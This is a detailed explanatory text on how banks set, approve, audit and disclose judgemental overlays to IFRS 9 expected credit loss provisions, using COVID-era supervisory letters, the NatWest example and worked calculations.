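Lockdowns hurt restaurants far more than software firms, but many loss models could not account for differences between industries. Saporta describes three ways UK banks tried to fix this. Some picked out the most exposed sectors and adjusted the risk ratings of all loans to them. Others examined a sample of borrowers in those sectors and applied the results to similar loans. A third group used the annual review of each business customer to assess whether the firm could survive the crisis and carry the debt it had taken on.

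To pick sectors, a bank needs little more than a list of borrowers by industry and an opinion about each industry. The method fails when the industry label is a poor guide to the borrower. For example, a laundry that washes hotel sheets may escape a downgrade because the bank has classified it under business services.

Sampling uses better information but takes longer. Suppose £200m of the loans are to 400 hotels and restaurants. In 2021 credit officers review 40 of them closely and estimate an average PD of 6%, where the model gives 1.2%. Applying this to the whole group adds £200m × 4.8% × 0.5 = £4.8m. But if the officers chose the 40 largest borrowers because those loans matter most, the result may not hold for the other 360. Say the 40 account for half the money, and the smaller firms, with less cash to fall back on, actually have a PD of 10%. The bank should then have added £6.8m.

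McCaul and Walter (2023), writing as ECB officials in *Overlays and in-model adjustments*, recommend representative sampling for this reason. They also praise banks that recalculate their borrowers' ratings under stress. For a restaurant, a bank would cut turnover by, say, 40%, work out whether the restaurant could still pay its interest, and rate it accordingly. This requires recent accounts, which are hard to get from a small firm during a lockdown, but not data on defaults in past pandemics.

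*A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026) offers a more formal way to extend the results of a sample. It was written by the main designers of the relevant parts of a Canadian exercise on climate risk. The method takes the changes in PD seen in a sample of loans with known features, generalises them to other loans, and runs the new PDs through the bank's ordinary ECL calculation. A bank could then base the increase on a hotel's size and debts instead of giving every hotel the average. The paper sets out the theory but does not test it against later defaults. The method also can't use a feature that the bank never recorded, such as how many of a hotel's guests come from abroad.

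### Raising LGDs

A crisis can also reduce what a bank recovers after a default. UK banks that adjusted for this marked down the collateral of companies in risky sectors, raised LGDs to the levels of earlier recessions, or assumed that recoveries from households would take longer because governments had banned repossessions. To make these adjustments, a bank needs current collateral values, records of past recoveries, and some idea of how it will treat customers who can't pay.

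Overlays to LGDs are often smaller than overlays to PDs. Raising the LGD on the £1,000m of loans from 50% to 60%, with a PD of 4%, increases the ECL from £20m to £24m. A delay in recovering the money has a smaller effect on its own. If a bank recovers half of a debt after one year and discounts at 5%, its LGD is 52.4%. If a ban on repossessions makes it wait two years, the LGD is 54.6%.

Most UK banks' recovery rates reflected good years, and few banks adjusted much for that. Lockdowns had delayed updates to collateral values, partly because nobody could visit the properties, so some banks were estimating LGDs from old valuations. Raising an LGD never moves a loan to Stage 2, and a bank risks double counting if it takes its LGD from the last recession and then applies it in a scenario that already includes a fall in house prices.

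### Moving groups of loans to Stage 2

If a bank knows that a group of borrowers has become riskier but can't tell which of them will fail, it can move the whole group to Stage 2. Supervisors call this collective staging. The bank needs to identify a characteristic the borrowers share and have a reason to think this characteristic has significantly raised their risk of default. It also needs a probability of default (PD) over the loans' remaining life.

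In the June 2021 example, the provision after judgement is £12.5m. If the analysts move £200m of loans to Stage 2, with a lifetime PD of 12%, those loans need a provision of £200m × 0.12 × 0.5 = £12m. The other £800m stay in Stage 1 with a PD of 2.5% and need £10m. The total provision rises to £22m, so the adjustment to the model's £6m becomes +£16m.

The extra £9.5m comes entirely from counting expected losses over five years instead of one. A PD of 2.5% a year adds up to about 12% over five years, so the analysts expect these borrowers to default at the same yearly rate as before. Each further £100m moved to Stage 2 adds £4.75m.

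In June 2021, UK banks had between 9% and 31% of their corporate loans in Stage 2, and between 7% and 31% of their credit card balances. In the example, a bank with 9% of the £1,000m of loans in Stage 2 would make provisions of about £16.8m, and one with 31% would make provisions of about £27.2m. Some of the variation between UK banks reflected different customers and economic forecasts, but Saporta was concerned that the banks' criteria might also respond differently to the same change in risk.

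If the characteristic that borrowers share is a poor guide to credit risk, collective staging moves healthy borrowers to Stage 2 along with weak ones, which is why the accounting board had warned against moving every loan with a payment holiday. Banks in the EU seldom used collective staging, which the EBA found surprising at a time of such uncertainty. Banks that had used it or similar adjustments by June 2020 reported more transfers to Stage 2, but this is almost true by definition and doesn't show that they moved the right loans.

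### Adding a lump sum

The simplest overlay is a lump sum added to the total. A bank can set one in an afternoon, with only an estimate of the loss and a one-sentence explanation. If the bank expects losses but has no idea where they will occur, a lump sum may be the only overlay it can justify.

A lump sum also goes out of date quickly. If customers repay £200m of the £1,000m, a higher PD automatically applies to the remaining £800m, while a lump sum of £5m stays at £5m until somebody changes it. The lump sum doesn't identify the loans at risk, so the bank can't use it to set prices for new ones. And because it doesn't change the PDs, it moves no loans to Stage 2.

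McCaul and Walter also object on mathematical grounds that overlays on the total systematically underestimate losses when several risks act together. Suppose a shock raises the PD from 4% to 6% and the LGD from 50% to 60%. Taken separately, the higher PD adds £10m to the ECL of £20m and the higher LGD adds £4m, which makes £34m. But the true figure is £1,000m × 0.06 × 0.6 = £36m, because the bank also loses more on each of the additional defaults. However, this error comes from adding the separate effects, so an analyst who calculates the £36m correctly and then books £16m as a lump sum gets the right total, although the staging is still wrong.

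They also found that in September 2022, the 31 banks in their sample that made overlays only as lump sums on the total held significantly lower provisions, relative to their performing loans, than the eight that made overlays on PDs. Eight is a small group, and banks with safer borrowers may both need smaller provisions and put less effort into calculating them. But the difference is what one would expect if lump sums leave out the cost of moving loans to Stage 2.

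### The ECB's findings on later risks

The ECB reviewed these methods across 51 banks in 2022 and again for the end of 2023. By then, concerns had shifted from lockdowns to energy supply, inflation, war, climate change and, in the second round, high interest rates. Banks were still using overlays, which made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans, with no sign of a decline. In September 2022, the share at individual banks ranged from zero to well over 70%.

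One of the most common faults was the umbrella overlay, a single amount that covers several unrelated risks or very different groups of borrowers. A bank might hold £10m against "energy prices, inflation and geopolitical tension". If energy prices fall, the bank cannot tell how much to release, because it never worked out how much was for energy. An umbrella overlay also makes it hard to notice that a risk is missing. A third of the banks still had no sound process for handling information and relied too much on purely subjective judgement. In November 2023, the European Banking Authority made a similar complaint about how banks set the size of their overlays.

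Between 12% and 21% of the banks, depending on the risk, relied mainly on their old models to pick up new risks through the GDP forecast. The ECB objects that a trade war could ruin firms that depend on exports yet leave GDP unchanged. Relying on overall GDP growth also understates losses when industries fare differently, because defaults rise faster in bad conditions than they fall in good ones. Suppose half the bank's borrowers are in industries that shrink by 7%, the rest are in industries that grow by 5%, and the doubling equation holds for each industry. The PDs are 16% and 1%, so the average is 8.5%. Overall growth is −1%, and a bank that puts only this figure into the equation gets a PD of 4% and provides £20m instead of £42.5m.

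The ECB found the worst failings in staging, where many banks ignored risks they had already provided for. One bank applied lifetime losses to commercial property loans without moving the borrowers to Stage 2. At the end of 2023, 49% of the banks let their adjustments affect staging at least partly, up from 43% a year earlier, and 38% used collective staging, up from 29%. The banks that did neither had lower provisions and fewer loans in Stage 2. The ECB points out that better information about credit risk tends to raise provisions, so banks have an incentive not to look for it.

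A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) reports that the UK regulator still considered model risk elevated, because current threats differ from those the models were built to capture, and wanted banks to check whether their adjustments covered everything they should.

### Whether an overlay is better than a model with too little data

Despite these complaints, the ECB prefers an overlay to a model stretched to include a new risk without enough data, because stretching the model lowers its quality.

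A small calculation supports this. Suppose a bank has three years of data, with growth of −4%, −1% and +2% and PDs of 8%, 4% and 2%. The rule that the PD doubles for every three points of lost growth fits them exactly. The bank now adds 2020, when GDP fell by 10% but state support kept the PD at 2%, and refits the equation. The best-fitting line through the logarithms of the four PDs is almost flat, and gives a PD of about 3.4% whatever the growth. In the next ordinary recession, with growth of −4% and no special support, the new equation predicts an ECL of about £17m instead of £40m. A real bank has more than three years of data, but a year so far from the others would still strongly affect the result.

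Adding a term for state support doesn't fix the model, because the bank has seen only one year of support on this scale and the term would also absorb whatever else was unusual about 2020. It would imply that support divides the PD by 16, from 32% to 2%, and the model would apply the same factor to the next government's scheme, even if that scheme were much less generous. An overlay of the wrong size does less lasting damage, because the bank can remove it the following quarter and the model's equation is unchanged.

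That is a good argument for keeping a single strange year out of the model, but it doesn't show that the overlay is accurate. The analysts who assumed that support would prevent half of the extra defaults had no more data than the model did, and they worked for a bank with an interest in the answer. The ECB's own figures add to this concern, because overlays rose with banks' profits before provisions while the models' output did not. A model fitted on too little data may be badly wrong, but its output isn't influenced by the profit the chief executive has promised. The ECB also didn't compare either approach with later losses, so its preference rests on reasoning about model quality rather than a record of better forecasts.

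The choice is also less stark than it sounds, because a bank can base an overlay on evidence it collects during a crisis. It can re-rate borrowers under stress or sample a sector, using information about cash, debts and turnover. Both methods leave much less room for picking a convenient total. The ECB recommends simulations and scenario analysis for much the same reason. Its case for overlays is strong when banks use such methods, but weak when they choose a lump sum that looks about right.

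## Justifying and approving an overlay

Analysts who have calculated an overlay still have to persuade colleagues to accept it. In the June 2021 example, they added £6.5m to a model output of £6m because they saw a one-in-four chance that state support had only postponed defaults. Nobody could prove that figure right or wrong at the time, but a colleague could check whether the overlay corrected a known fault in the model and whether the people who chose it had anything to gain.

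Within one week in spring 2020, officials told banks both to rely on overlays and to approve them with care. Detailed UK principles for doing this took effect only four years later.

### What officials told banks in spring 2020

On 26 March, as British banks were about to close their first-quarter accounts, Woods (2020), the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, warned their chief executives in *Covid-19* that they had very little of the "reasonable and supportable" information about the future that IFRS 9 requires. Published forecasts lagged behind the governments' measures, so any substantial change to the ECL that quarter would have to come mainly from overlays. Woods called high-quality governance of these overlays essential. Banks also had to avoid counting the same losses twice if they already held adjustments for other uncertainties, such as Britain's departure from the EU.

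The next day, the accounting board called on banks to consider overlays. In *IFRS 9 and covid-19*, it also told them to update their economic scenarios and weights, so a bank that used an overlay still had to update its forecast.

On 1 April 2020, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board wrote to the largest euro-area banks, asking them to avoid "excessively procyclical assumptions" and to pay particular attention to how they governed overlays (Enria, 2020, *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic*).

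Neither the board nor the two supervisors specified who should approve an overlay or what documents should support it. The supervisors also had no power to change IFRS 9. Woods acknowledged that setting, interpreting and enforcing accounting standards was not the regulator's role, and left each bank to form its own view of its provisions.

### Protecting lending and recognising losses

A rule is procyclical if it makes booms bigger and slumps deeper. Suppose a bank must hold £1 of capital for every £10 it lends and has none to spare. If it raises its provision by £20m, it has to lend £200m less or find new capital. If every bank does this at once, sound firms lose their credit and some fail, which causes the losses the banks feared. This is why Woods warned that overstating the ECL could tighten credit unnecessarily.

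The case for recognising losses early led to IFRS 9 after the previous crisis. A bank that records losses late may pay dividends out of money it will soon need, and may miss the chance to help a struggling borrower while help would still work.

In March 2020 the banks pressed for leniency. In the European Banking Federation's *EBF letter to IASB on accounting implications of Covid-19* (2020), the lobby group's chief executive asked the accounting board for a statement on relief measures such as payment holidays. He wanted it to distinguish borrowers who were temporarily short of cash from those whose credit risk had risen significantly. The board published its statement, which included a warning about payment holidays, on the same day, so the letter probably had little influence on it. The UK guidance pleased the industry, to judge by the headline of GlobalCapital's *‘Significant win’ for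 UK banks as PRA takes first steps*.

Enria would not object if a bank assumed that the economy would rebound within 2020, which was a large concession by the ECB. Suppose the pandemic triples the PD on the £1,000m of five-year loans, from 2% to 6% a year. If the bank expects the PD to return to 2% after one year, the average over the life of the loans is 2.8%, and the bank might reasonably leave them in Stage 1 with a provision of £30m. If it expects the PD to stay at 6% for all five years, the loans move to Stage 2 and need a provision of about £133m. The provision therefore differs by about £100m depending on an assumption that nobody could test in April.

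Most of the specific advice from Woods also lowered provisions. He told banks to treat the shock as temporary, return their forecasts to the long-term trend sooner, and not move loans to Stage 2 just because borrowers had taken payment holidays. This was reasonable, since the models did not account for state support and many overreacted. But a committee member who thought a provision too low in April 2020 had to argue against the supervisor as well as the analysts.

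Officials could also protect lending through the capital rules. Woods reminded banks that during 2020 they could add back up to 70% of new provisions to their capital. If a bank adds back the full 70%, a £20m provision reduces its capital by only £6m, and it has to cut lending by £60m instead of £200m. This is a better way to maintain lending than a low provision, because shareholders can still see the bank's honest estimate of its losses.

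### The ECB's letter of December 2020

By December the ECB was more worried about late recognition. Enria (2020), in *Identification and measurement of credit risk*, told banks they had applied the April guidance in very different ways. Some had waited to see what happened, even though payment holidays were hiding the missed payments that normally reveal trouble. Others had raised the thresholds for moving loans to Stage 2. He also told banks not to set a target for the amount of loans in Stage 2 and work backwards from it.

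The ECB warned banks in a blog post that failing to act would hurt them later. BloombergQuint's *European Banks Warned By ECB to Avoid Letting Bad Loans Pile Up* reported that lenders had until then had some flexibility to delay provisions.

Under a test in the December letter, overlays had to point in the same direction as objective evidence such as economic forecasts. This test needs care, because in the June 2020 example the overlay lowered the model's ECL by £10m even though the forecasts were terrible. But the provision had still doubled from its normal £10m to £20m, so the bank had responded to the bad news, and anyone could verify that the state was paying wages.

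Enria wanted banks generally to avoid "management overrides", in which managers set aside an established quantitative method. He wanted any override to affect only a small part of the bank's loans, for a limited time. The time limit proved optimistic because models were slow to recover, and in 2024 the ECB accepted that overlays might remain necessary for the time being.

At some banks, directors, top managers and internal audit had been too little involved in the response to the pandemic. Enria also saw a danger that banks in a hurry would merge jobs they normally keep apart, such as granting loans and monitoring them. Each bank had to reply by 31 January 2021, and its board had to approve the reply.

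The ECB had good reason to change its emphasis, because banks knew far more in December than in April. For the same reason, an overlay proposal should record what the bank knew at the time. Otherwise a later reviewer may blame the analysts for missing something that nobody could have known.

### A £409m overlay at NatWest

NatWest's post-model adjustments rose from £282m at the end of 2019 to £995m at the end of 2020, according to the *Risk and capital management report* in NatWest Group's annual report. The largest was a £409m overlay on Commercial Banking loans. Managers feared that recovering debts would take longer and bring in less than in the past, and that individual borrowers might fail for reasons specific to them. The bank described this reasoning as a "judgemental thesis".

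The first concern reflects a real limitation, because a model built on past recoveries cannot predict how a pandemic will affect them. But NatWest Group gives a single figure for both concerns. If recoveries turned out normal, an outsider could not tell how much of the £409m the bank should release.

The bank gave more specific reasons for some of its smaller adjustments. It added £7m to cover a known weakness in its mortgage PD model until staff could fix it, and £19m because of delays in flagging loans whose risk had risen significantly. It also added £103m for mortgages at its Irish subsidiary, Ulster Bank, because it was concerned that losses from defaults in the coming year would be much higher than the model predicted. In its published explanation for that adjustment, the bank disagreed with the model's result but did not identify what was wrong with the model.

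Another £49m came from overruling the bank's own monitoring, which showed that some PD models were predicting too many losses. A bank would normally respond by recalibrating the models and releasing provisions. Managers refused because they thought state support had made borrowers' records look better than they otherwise would have. Their concern was reasonable, but a bank could use the same argument to block a release for years. Whoever approves such an adjustment should ask when the bank will have repayment data that support has not distorted.

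NatWest Group said all the adjustments received "formal approval through provisioning governance". Managers' judgement also affected the models' own output. The bank had previously chosen its scenario weights by comparing each scenario with 1,000 model runs. In 2020, GDP was too volatile for this to work, so its experts chose the weights subjectively, giving 40% to the central scenario and 40% to the two worse ones combined. The weights affect the modelled ECL, so a committee that reviewed only the list of post-model adjustments would not see their effect.

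### What the proposal should contain

The Prudential Regulation Authority has since set out what a bank should document. Principle 3.4 covers adjustments that developers find necessary while building a model, including changes to its inputs and assumptions. Principle 5.1 covers adjustments to the output when the model does not adequately reflect a risk. For the June 2021 overlay, the main entries might look like this:

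| What the bank should document | June 2021 overlay |
|---|---|
| Limitation of the model | It treats low arrears as a sign of low risk, even when state support is keeping them low |
| Method | A one-in-four chance that support postponed defaults, which gives a PD of 2.5% instead of 1.2% |
| ECL without and with the overlay | £6m and £12.5m |
| When to reduce or remove it | Once support has ended, staff update the chance of postponement each quarter from missed payments |
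| Trigger for further validation and repair | The overlay is still in place after four quarters |

Showing both results matters because directors who see only £12.5m may think the model produced it, when more than half comes from judgement. It also helps to show how sensitive the provision is to the chance of postponement. Here each extra ten percentage points adds £1m, so a committee that chooses 50% over 25% knows it is adding £2.5m.

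Under Principle 3.4, the model's owners or developers must be able to show a clear link between the limitation and the adjustment, and must plan how to fix the limitation. After the pandemic, a sensible plan might be to leave 2020 out of the data and wait for normal years. If a bank keeps making the same adjustment for the same reason, the PRA expects it to consider whether the model needs recalibrating or rebuilding.

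Staff must also consider other models that use the adjusted figure. Suppose a rating model supplies PDs to the loss model, and credit officers have already raised hotels' PDs. If the provisioning team then adds an overlay for hotels, the bank counts the same risk twice. The owners of both models need to know about both changes.

### Who reviews and approves it

In a large bank, credit risk or modelling staff usually write the proposal for an overlay. Someone independent then reviews it, a committee of senior managers challenges it, and the largest overlays go to a committee of the board. The PRA expects senior managers to support adjustments for important models or loan portfolios, but it doesn't prescribe this exact route and lets the bank decide whether senior managers, the risk committee or the audit committee should approve them. In the UK the board must approve the annual accounts, so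 the directors are ultimately responsible for the provision in them.

The independent reviewer of the June 2021 overlay would check whether it still suits the bank's current loans and whether the reasoning makes business sense. If the 4% PD for postponed defaults came from a sample of restaurants, it would not represent a loan book of mostly salaried borrowers. The final provision should also look plausible. At £12.5m, it is a quarter higher than before the pandemic, which is easier to believe than the model's estimate that risk has fallen by 40%. The reviewer would also ask whether unusual data or the model's design caused the error.

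A committee needs to see the main assumptions behind a proposal while there is still time to change them. Several UK banks changed their scenario weights late in the process, and a committee that sees a proposal on the last day before the accounts close can do little to challenge the analysts.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority consulted on its principles, some respondents warned that excessive demands would discourage banks from using adjustments. The regulator changed the text to allow for proportionality, so a small overlay needs a lighter review than a large one. This is sensible because staff might otherwise leave a known £100,000 error uncorrected to avoid the paperwork. But twenty overlays of £500,000 add up to £10m, so someone should also review the total.

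Overrides also count as post-model adjustments in the UK, but no committee could examine every loan an underwriter approves against the scorecard's recommendation. The practical solution is for the committee to approve the rules for overrides and for other staff to study the results in bulk. Principle 4.4 calls for this kind of analysis as part of regular monitoring.

### UK and US guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. It has one sentence on overlays, which states that a model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy.

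| | UK principles | US guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | Mainly those with over $30bn in assets |
| Grounds for an overlay | A risk that the model does not adequately reflect | A model that no longer performs as expected |
| Results with and without the overlay | Expected | Not specified |
| Independent review | Expected for every adjustment | Objective experts challenge models, with nothing specific to overlays |
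| Criteria for removal | Expected | Not specified |
| Overrides | Count as post-model adjustments | Not specified |

SR 11-7 called for banks to track how their overrides performed, and described a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model might need revision. The monitoring section of the new guidance does not mention overrides.

The two texts also differ in force. The Federal Reserve states that its guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. US agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The UK principles are not binding rules either, and the Prudential Regulation Authority added the word "should" to show that they are expectations. But the regulator planned to assess a sample of banks in the first year, and every bank covered must make a senior manager responsible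 for managing model risk. A UK bank that approves overlays without independent review can therefore expect its supervisor to ask for its reasons.

American banks still have to justify overlays on loan losses, because the separate interagency statement on allowances covers qualitative adjustments. The new model guidance gives them more freedom over the process, which suits banks with simple models. But staff under pressure, as in March 2020, may skip steps that nobody requires.

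### Whether risk staff or accountants should lead

In its 2024 review, the ECB found that 65% of banks had a process for identifying new risks often enough and deciding which overlays to record. However, 44% did not describe a clear allocation of tasks, including how to escalate a problem, and reported little or no involvement by finance and business units. If both figures cover the same banks, at least 9% had such a process but did not clearly describe who did what. Governance and controls had improved, but the ECB rated them satisfactory at only 30 banks, fewer than 60% of those it reviewed.

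At the banks that allocated tasks poorly, risk staff took the initiative and few people checked their work. The ECB fears that risk staff rely too much on statistical models and so overlook risks for which there are no historical data. It wants accountants to be more involved, since they have for centuries dealt with risks that nobody can model. An accountant who sets aside money for a lawsuit, for example, has to estimate its cost without data on many identical cases.

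The argument has some force, but the ECB did not show that banks whose accountants were more involved made more accurate provisions. Risk staff know the borrowers and the model's weaknesses better, and an overlay has to correct such a weakness. Finance staff also work closely with the people who promise profits to investors, so they may have a stake in the size of the provision.

Risk staff should probably propose and calculate an overlay. Accountants should be able to send it back if the evidence is too weak for IFRS 9 or the accounts already include the loss. Neither group should make the final decision. If risk staff propose £6.5m and the accountants would accept only £4m, the committee should see both figures and the assumption that explains the difference.

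## Auditing an overlay

After a committee has approved an overlay, the bank's external auditors have to decide whether the provision in the accounts is reasonable. They can test the loan records, the calculation and the few assumptions behind £12.5m of expected losses before the losses occur. They can't confirm the figure by writing to whoever holds the money, as they would for a cash balance.

### What the auditing standard requires

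Auditors in many countries follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) or a national version of them. The IAASB's standard on accounting estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2019, so most auditors first used it on the accounts for 2020.

The standard requires auditors to consider how uncertain, complex and subjective an estimate is, and to do more work where the risk of error is higher. They can test an estimate by looking at what happened between the end of the year and the day they sign their report, by testing how the bank made the estimate, or by making their own and comparing the two. In early 2021, two months of repayments revealed little about borrowers on payment holidays, so auditors had to rely mainly on the second and third methods.

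ISA 540 also requires auditors to evaluate whether an adjustment to a complex model's output is appropriate and fits the purpose of the accounting rule. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate, so an overlay that adds a safety margin fails this test even if the bank's managers think it prudent. Auditors must also review how last year's estimates turned out, and must not look only for evidence that supports the bank's figure.

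According to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), the board aimed to complete a review of the standard in the last quarter of 2026.

### Testing the June 2021 overlay

In the June 2021 example, analysts added £6.5m to a model output of £6m. The auditors would first check that the £1,000m loan total matches the bank's lending system, and trace a sample of loans to contracts and payment records. They would also check any data that staff collected for the overlay, such as a manually compiled list of borrowers on payment holidays.

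Recalculating the £12.5m takes a minute, but a mismatch between versions is easier to miss. If staff rerun the model with corrected data on the last evening and it now gives £7m, the overlay has to fall from £6.5m to £5.5m to keep the total at £12.5m. If nobody changes it, the bank reports £13.5m, which no committee approved.

No document can prove there was a one-in-four chance that state support had only postponed defaults, but the auditors can ask what evidence the analysts had and decide which other probabilities it would support. If they would accept any probability from 15% to 40%, reasonable provisions run from £11.5m to £14m, and they would accept the bank's £12.5m. If the bank had chosen £9m, the auditors would report a misstatement of £2.5m, the distance to the nearest end of their range.

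That range is wide for a bank of this size. Auditors often treat an error of around 5% of pre-tax profit as material, meaning large enough to influence readers of the accounts. For a bank that earns £40m, this is £2m, and moving the provision from one end of the range to the other would change profit by more than that. The guidance in ISA 540 allows for this, because more audit work doesn't make the future more certain.

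It also leaves room for bias. A bank that provides £14m in a good year and £11.5m in a bad one has chosen a reasonable figure both times, but the lower figure adds £2.5m to profit in the bad year, when managers most want it. ISA 540 therefore requires auditors to look for signs of bias across the bank's judgements, even when each is reasonable on its own. They can list the judgements behind the provision, note whether each one raised or lowered profit, and compare the list with last year's. The *Review of academic literature* (2023) by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which wrote IFRS 9, describes mixed evidence from before the pandemic on whether the standard increased earnings management.

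The bank's other forecasts provide another check. If the annual budget assumes that hotels will be full by autumn and the overlay assumes that many of them will close, at least one of the two needs correcting. (A stress test need not match the overlay, because the bank deliberately makes it harsher than what it expects.) Saporta found that when risk managers at UK banks forecast cash flows for individual borrowers already in default, the banks lacked checks that these forecasts agreed with the economic scenarios used elsewhere in the provision.

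Auditors can also compare the bank with its peers. In June 2021, using several scenarios instead of the central one alone raised the ECL by 11% at the average UK bank, but the effect ranged from nothing to 41%. If a bank's ECL didn't change, its auditors should ask why its downturn scenarios made no difference. Banks also compared themselves with peers, but they tended to compare only the forecasts, without working out how the differences affected the ECL. An unemployment forecast one percentage point below everyone else's might lower a bank's provision by 1% or by 20%.

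Agreement with other banks is weak evidence for an overlay in a crisis. Saporta noted that early in the pandemic there was no effective consensus about the economy, and that auditors and banks had little timely, comparable data. Banks that use similar models and read the same forecasts can also make the same mistake.

### The overlay nobody made

These tests apply only to existing overlays. To find a missing overlay, auditors have to start from the risks and the models' known weaknesses, then ask how the bank dealt with each. It may have corrected the model, made an overlay, or shown that the effect was too small to matter. If it did none of these, the provision may be incomplete.

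| Where auditors can look | What they might find |
|---|---|
| Validation reports | The model treats hotels and software firms alike, and the bank has no overlay for hotels |
| Credit officers' watchlists | Officers are worried about loans that are still in Stage 1 |
| Dates of property valuations | The bank is using values from before the lockdown |
| Other banks' accounts | Competitors with similar borrowers have provided for a risk that this bank doesn't mention |

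The watchlist check would have been useful in 2021. Some UK banks put every business loan on their watchlist into Stage 2, while a few left some in Stage 1. Only one bank had adjusted its LGDs for the greater likelihood that customers would get easier repayment terms once state support ended. Other banks may have had good reasons not to, or may not have thought of it. An auditor can tell the difference only if the bank recorded that it had considered the adjustment.

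Saporta wanted banks to keep better records of the simplifications in their models. Many LGD models, for instance, rest on the assumption that recoveries depend little on the state of the economy. A simplification like this can distort the provision enough to need its own overlay. Banks seemed to accept that some of their simplifications had failed in the pandemic, but they did little sensitivity analysis to see whether these biased the result.

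### How UK auditors report to the supervisor

The auditors of a large UK bank also report to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), under an arrangement called written auditor reporting. *Major UK banks ECL capabilities have improved* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes the arrangement, which covers banks and building societies with balance sheets above £50bn. Each year their auditors answer the PRA's questions about particular parts of the audit, and around the end of September the PRA publishes a letter to finance chiefs with the main findings.

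Saporta's letter of September 2021 came from this process and mostly concerns the 2020 accounts. It names no bank or auditor. Supervisors discuss individual banks in separate meetings with the auditors, and the chair of the bank's audit committee attends some of these meetings.

The supervisor gets evidence from people who have examined the bank's files, and can compare banks that have different auditors. The public gets much less information. When the letter refers to "some firms", readers can't tell whether that means two banks or most of them. The letter also combines the auditors' reports with the supervisor's own discussions, so it isn't always clear who observed a problem.

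### Controls in the 2021 round

Banks made their pandemic adjustments with a large amount of ad hoc data and many new models outside their normal controls. A bank would ordinarily validate a loss model before relying on it, but if an analyst built a spreadsheet in April 2020 to estimate losses on loans to restaurants, the result could go into the same accounts with far less checking.

Validation did not cover all the important models and data behind the ECL, including new ones that banks had introduced to calculate large COVID adjustments. Banks checked some of this new work with hastily adapted controls, and Saporta saw little evidence that they had planned how to expand their controls in a crisis.

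Some banks postponed independent model reviews to free staff for adjustments, so they reviewed their models less just when the models were failing. The decision was understandable, since few people can do either job and the accounts have a deadline. Saporta took the numerous other control failures as a sign that modelling teams were overstretched. Banks also needed better ways to combine the results of their model tests, so that managers could see whether the errors were mostly in one direction.

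Auditors increasingly reran the banks' calculations themselves and recoded models, writing their own versions of the banks' programs. If both versions give £30m from the same data, the bank's program probably does what its documentation describes. The match doesn't show that the design is right, because if the bank's model leaves out state support, an accurate copy will too. But with a working copy, auditors can raise the unemployment rate by three points and see whether the PD changes. Saporta thought this work made auditors more likely to notice models that did not respond to changes in risk, but did not report how many such models they found.

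The letter called for controls that can adapt when a bank suddenly needs more ad hoc data. A bank could, for example, agree in advance on a one-day check for any new spreadsheet that affects the provision. A second analyst would recalculate the result for twenty loans, confirm where the data came from and record who may change the file. Full validation could follow within three months.

Auditors make mistakes as well. In July 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, called it unacceptable that KPMG's audits of banks had needed improvement for the third year running. That finding was about bank audits in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how well auditors tested overlays.

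### Back-testing with and without the overlay

To back-test the June 2021 overlay as Saporta advises, the bank would record the model's £6m and the final £12.5m, follow the same loans for a year, and compare both figures with the actual losses.

| Loss in the following year | Model's estimate of £6m | Provision of £12.5m |
|---|---|---|
| £6m | Correct | £6.5m too high |
| £10m | £4m too low | £2.5m too high |
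| £12.5m | £6.5m too low | Correct |
| £20m | £14m too low | £7.5m too low |

If the bank tests only the provision and loses £12.5m, the forecast looks perfect, and nobody notices that the model missed more than half of the loss. The bank might then remove the overlay and rely on a model that still doesn't work. If it tests only the model, it can't tell whether the analysts' judgement improved anything.

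One result is little evidence about that judgement. The analysts expected a loss of either £10m or £20m, so a provision at the £12.5m average would not match either outcome. If the loss is £10m, the provision was £2.5m too high, even if one in four was the right chance of a £20m loss. A loss of £6m would be more troubling, because it is well below both outcomes they considered.

The bank should also test each group of loans separately. Suppose an overlay of £10m contains £7m for hotels and £3m for shops, and the model then underestimates losses by £3m on hotels and £7m on shops. The overlay's total is right, but the bank misjudged both groups.

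### What auditors told the public

Under the international standards, an auditor's published report must describe the most significant matters in the audit, called key audit matters. The US equivalent, a critical audit matter, must concern something material and have required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement from the auditor.

*Empirical results for expected credit losses of G-SIBs during COVID-19* (Brouwer, Huttenhuis and ter Hoeven, 2021) examines the 2020 accounts of 27 of the world's most important banks, from Europe, North America and China.

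| | Banks using IFRS | Banks using US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the study | 18 | 9 |
| Auditor listed credit losses as a key or critical matter | 18 | 7 |
| Auditor also named COVID-19 in that matter | 16 | 2 |
| Bank explained its overlay | 10 | 5 |

Among the banks under US rules, only State Street and Morgan Stanley had auditors who did not list credit losses, and both banks had relatively small provisions. The US banks were switching to expected-loss accounting that same year, and their auditors often wrote about the switch instead of the pandemic, so the difference over COVID-19 doesn't necessarily mean that American auditors took the pandemic less seriously.

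Auditors use key audit matters to report where they concentrated and, usually, what work they did. Listing a matter does not mean that the auditor found anything wrong, and the auditor gives no separate opinion on the overlay. When every auditor of an IFRS bank lists credit losses, an investor can't tell a careful bank from a careless one by the listing alone.

Only 15 of the 27 banks explained their overlays. Brouwer and colleagues found that banks seldom gave the amount, and singled out Standard Chartered as an example of good practice. The bank reported a COVID-19 overlay of $359m, with $197m for corporate and commercial customers and $162m for retail customers. It named the committee that approved the overlay and said it reassessed the overlay every quarter.

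### Disclosure rules

The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment* (2024) concluded that the ECL rules were working as intended. Respondents thought overlays were useful when models lacked data, but complained that banks often failed to explain why they had made one or how they had decided its size. The IASB decided to consider better disclosure rather than change IFRS 9. When it wrote the standard, it had avoided listing acceptable methods, in case a list ruled out other good methods or looked like unconditional approval of those on it.

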